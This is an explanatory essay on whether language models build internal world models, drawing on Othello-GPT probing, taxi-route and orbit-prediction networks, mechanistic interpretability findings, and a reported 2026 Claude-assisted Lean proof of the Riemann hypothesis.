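Finding and changing the internal model of something that seems to understand would help show whether its understanding depends on that model. Researchers can seldom do this with a brain, but they can with a language model, a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and calculates another list for the next layer. Researchers can record every activation, change any of them and rerun the network from that point.

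Many critics have held that language models only learn which words tend to follow which and so resemble Block's look-up machine. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reply that the training task doesn't determine how a network performs it. The network might rely on word counts or contain a model of whatever produced the words.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

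The best-known evidence for such a model comes from work in 2022 and 2023 on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because one move can change many squares, a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

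Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of 20 million games of random legal moves. The transcripts contained only the names of squares, such as E3 or D6, with no description of the board or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. The researchers also trained a copy without any of the games that begin with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, which shows that the model had not simply memorised games.

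To see whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a probe, a much smaller network that tries to read information from the activations of a larger one. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on many transcripts and record the activations at one layer after each move.
2. Work out from the rules what was on each square at that moment.
3. Train the probe to predict, from the activations alone, whether each square is black, white or empty.
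4. Test the probe on positions it has not seen, and repeat the procedure on an untrained network for comparison.

The best probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. Probes of the same kind got about a quarter wrong on an untrained network, so the best probe was not just computing the board itself from traces of the moves.

A successful probe shows only that an observer can recover the board from the network's activations, which is enough for a model in the weak sense. To test whether the network used that information, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe reported a change to one square, such as E6 turning from white to black, and let the network continue from there. They then compared its predictions with the legal moves in the altered position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. In 1,000 test cases, it made an average of 0.12 errors, compared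 with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, the altered positions could never arise in legal play, so no record of past games could have supplied the correct moves. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these, compared with 2.59 without the intervention.

One doubt remained. A simpler, linear probe never got fewer than 20 per cent of squares wrong, so perhaps the more powerful probe was doing too much of the work. A linear probe only calculates a weighted sum,

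score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong thing. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent. Linear probes could then identify up to 99.6 per cent of squares. The researchers could also change a disc's owner by adding a single list of numbers to the activations, and this reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per case.

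Later work repeated the finding in larger networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without using labelled examples. The models had learned similar representations of the board.

Othello-GPT therefore meets both halves of Yildirim and Paul's definition of a world-model, since its internal board mirrors the real one and affects its predictions. But like the vacuum cleaner's floor plan, this board mainly records the current state. When researchers change the position on the internal board, the network predicts legal moves for the new position, but these experiments don't show it simulating a move to predict the position that would follow.

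### Shortcuts alongside the board

The network uses more than its inner board to produce moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. Late in a game few squares are empty, and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Altering the inner board still changed the network's late moves in the expected way, which suggests that it uses both methods.

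Beckmann and Queloz describe further research from 2024 that found many local rules in the network. One updates particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how long the game has lasted and favour edge squares towards the end.

Some evidence also suggests that networks keep only as much of the board as they need. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks of a different design that could already predict Othello moves and trained them further to report the whole board. The networks' reported boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. This is compatible with the success of the probes, because even a probe that classifies 99.6 per cent of squares correctly would make at least one mistake on about a fifth of boards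 if its mistakes were independent.

### A taxi that loses its place

A program can do well at predicting legal moves without tracking the state of the game. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and play until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random contains no information about them, yet its choices are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to argue for harder tests, which they applied to networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan.

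Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as north or south-west. One network learned from the shortest routes on a map of 4,580 intersections, another from routes that were shortest after the map's distances were changed slightly to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. Nearly all the turns the three networks predicted were legal. The first network found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

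The researchers then tried to draw the map that the third network's routes implied. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. Random errors alone could not explain this, because correct routes with the same error rate produced a much better map. The networks also had trouble with detours. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the turns with random legal ones, the first network completed only 8 per cent of its rides without an illegal turn. But the third still completed 74 per cent when they replaced three quarters of the turns.

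Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the real street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that this was wrong about the third network. They could read the taxi's position from the network's activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. For 89 per cent of legal turns, they could also recover which intersection the turn led to. They also replaced the activations for the taxi's current intersection with those for an intersection beside the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position.

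The network had a good map but sometimes got the taxi's position on it wrong. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap. When the taxi has travelled a long way and is still far from its destination, the pattern for its true position weakens and the pattern for a different intersection can dominate. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual one. When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The success rate for rides with detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent.

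In this respect the network is like the person who knows Newton's law of gravitation but uses the wrong distance. An observer who judges the map only by the mistakes will conclude that it is bad. The overlap has a benefit, because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns, so confusing them often does no harm.

The other two networks did have poor maps, as the table shows. The detours here were especially harsh, because three quarters of the time the researchers forced the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

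| Training routes | Intersections read reliably | Streets recovered | Rides without an illegal turn | Success despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 13% | 24% | 72% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 17% | 12% | 75% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89% | 91.5% | 63% |

The shortest-route network did its usual task very well without an accurate map but failed when something pushed it off its route, as a defender of models would expect. The comparison does not prove that the map made the difference, however, because the random-walk network was also much larger and had about forty times as much training data. A good map isn't the whole explanation either. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller network with a similar map succeeded in 77.5 per cent of rides with detours, apparently because it lost its place less often.

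### Kepler or Newton?

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network that predicts where planets will be has learned what makes them move. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions were almost perfect (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it further on examples of the force acting on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers in new cases. If the network had already learned Newton's law of gravitation, the formula would have matched that law, but the formulas were nonsensical and differed for each of five sets of solar systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where F is the force and m₁ is one of the two masses, didn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities.

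This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law, but it may not have needed the law, because Kepler's ellipses predict orbits without any mention of force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more basic obstacle in how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. The network learned their order only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate a force.

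Liu and colleagues gave a network ordinary numbers instead of tokens. They also added small errors to the positions in its training data, so that its own mistakes would be less likely to build up as it predicted one position after another. The network then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it came to represent forces. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time Δt,

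r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(previous) + a(Δt)²,

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration, which depends on where it is relative to the Sun. Fitting an ellipse takes at least three positions, even if we know where the Sun is.

Whether such a network learns a model like Kepler's or like Newton's can depend on how much of the past it is given. Both models predict the orbit, but only the Newtonian one helps answer questions such as how the orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. The original failure shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the Newtonian model, but it does not show that such networks cannot learn it.

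Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment on three language models that were current in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten of the corresponding forces, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. The models' training texts surely included Newton's law, so the models seem to have failed to recognise that it applied. The result doesn't show what later models can do.

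### Concepts, facts and principles

Whether a language model has an internal model of the world may be too coarse a question. Beckmann and Queloz start from the common idea that understanding is seeing connections, and distinguish three levels of understanding by what a network connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. The main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, in which researchers found a pattern of activations for the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and it responded more strongly to that bridge than to bridges in general. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the pattern affects what the model writes,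 and it can misrepresent the subject of a conversation.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects things with facts about them. Some of these connections stay fixed after training, such as the one between the bridge and San Francisco. Others change as the situation changes. The main evidence for these is Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. The best evidence for it comes from a small network that learned to add on a circle of 113 numbers, as we add hours on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it began to get nearly all the new ones right. The training favoured small weights, which discouraged the network from continuing to store separate answers.

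They worked out what the network was doing. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles by means of a rule from trigonometry,

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where a and b are the numbers to be added and k is the speed at which the numbers go round the circle. The right answer always scores 1, but at any one speed some wrong answers score nearly as high. The network deals with this by adding up the scores at five speeds. The table illustrates this with two speeds for 55 + 71.

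| Possible answer | Score at speed 1 | Score at speed 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

This network is close to a real-life version of LOOK-UP turning into EQUATION. It also satisfies both accounts of understanding, since it developed a compact inner structure and the ability to answer new questions at about the same time. But it only does addition on a circle of 113 numbers.

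Larger language models seem to mix such methods with cruder ones. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one process that estimates the total at about 92 and others that work out its final digits, which together give 95. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it combines a process that favours sports in general with one that favours basketball. Processes within a model can also conflict. Researchers found part of a language model that correctly determines whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but other parts can override it when the premises sound absurd.

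Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. They conclude that language models can have understanding at all three levels, but that you can't tell from a right answer whether understanding or a shortcut produced it. They acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but think that people, unlike language models, can override them and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. This difference is a good reason to be careful about trusting a language model's answers. It is a weaker reason to deny that the model understands, because a person who solves one problem with a principle and the next with a trick still understands the principle.

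### Fractured understanding

Freeborn reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of systematic understanding, which requires an adequate model that tracks real regularities, along with stable links to the target and a way to derive predictions. Freeborn argues that deep-learning systems often meet these conditions for some properties of some targets but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding in three ways. Their inner variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject, such as mass and distance. They don't explicitly reduce what they have learned to more basic principles. They also unify what they have learned only weakly, because their competence is made up of many pieces that each work in a limited area. Freeborn calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

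The mathematics of one common type of network shows why the pieces arise. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. However many units the network has, it can only join flat pieces together, like a curved roof made of flat panels. Suppose such a network learns how far a dropped object falls, and its output follows straight lines that join the correct distances at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. For 2.5 seconds it gives 31.9 metres, close to the 30.6 that EQUATION gives. But if its last line continues, it gives about 216 metres for 10 seconds instead of 490.

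A network with many short pieces can be extremely accurate within the range of its training data, so the pieces don't show that it has only memorised examples. Nor does the fact that a network can memorise everything prove that it has. Freeborn also cites a 2017 finding that the same kind of network can memorise meaningless labels perfectly, yet predict new cases well when the labels follow a real pattern.

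Freeborn doesn't extend the argument to what language models understand about the world. That would require answering first whether they understand human language, and then whether understanding language gives them an understanding of what it describes. The second question doesn't arise for Othello-GPT because its transcripts completely determine the board, whereas a text about Manhattan leaves out much about the city.

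### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Language models can now do much more than the systems in most of these studies. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct on 21 November after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

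This undermines arguments that language models in general don't understand because earlier ones failed at some task, though it doesn't change what researchers found inside the taxi and orbit networks. Beckmann and Queloz, for example, wrote that language models typically have trouble discovering new principles while working on a problem, rather than during training. That is hard to maintain as a general claim about a system that contributed so much to this proof.

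On an ability-based account, the proof is strong evidence that Claude understands a good deal about prime numbers. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so Claude had no stored answer to find. But someone can check a proof without understanding it, and could perhaps also find one by a long search without grasping why it works. To settle the matter, a defender of this account would ask whether Claude can also pick out the key idea, explain why a step is natural and adapt the method to related problems. The work already goes beyond the original conjecture by proving a generalised version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's checks confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Some of the understanding may belong to Alpöge, or to Alpöge and Claude working together, since a person with tools can also count as a system that understands.

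On a model-based account, the same achievement is indirect evidence of an internal model. Because Claude is finite and the proof was new, something inside it must capture mathematical regularities compactly. The proof does not show whether this is one connected model of the subject or many partial methods that happened to work together. Some defenders of models would accept either, while those who think understanding requires a unified structure would accept only the first. To find out, researchers would have to test this mathematics as they tested Othello, by finding the inner states that stand for the objects in the proof, altering them, and seeing whether Claude's reasoning changes as it should.
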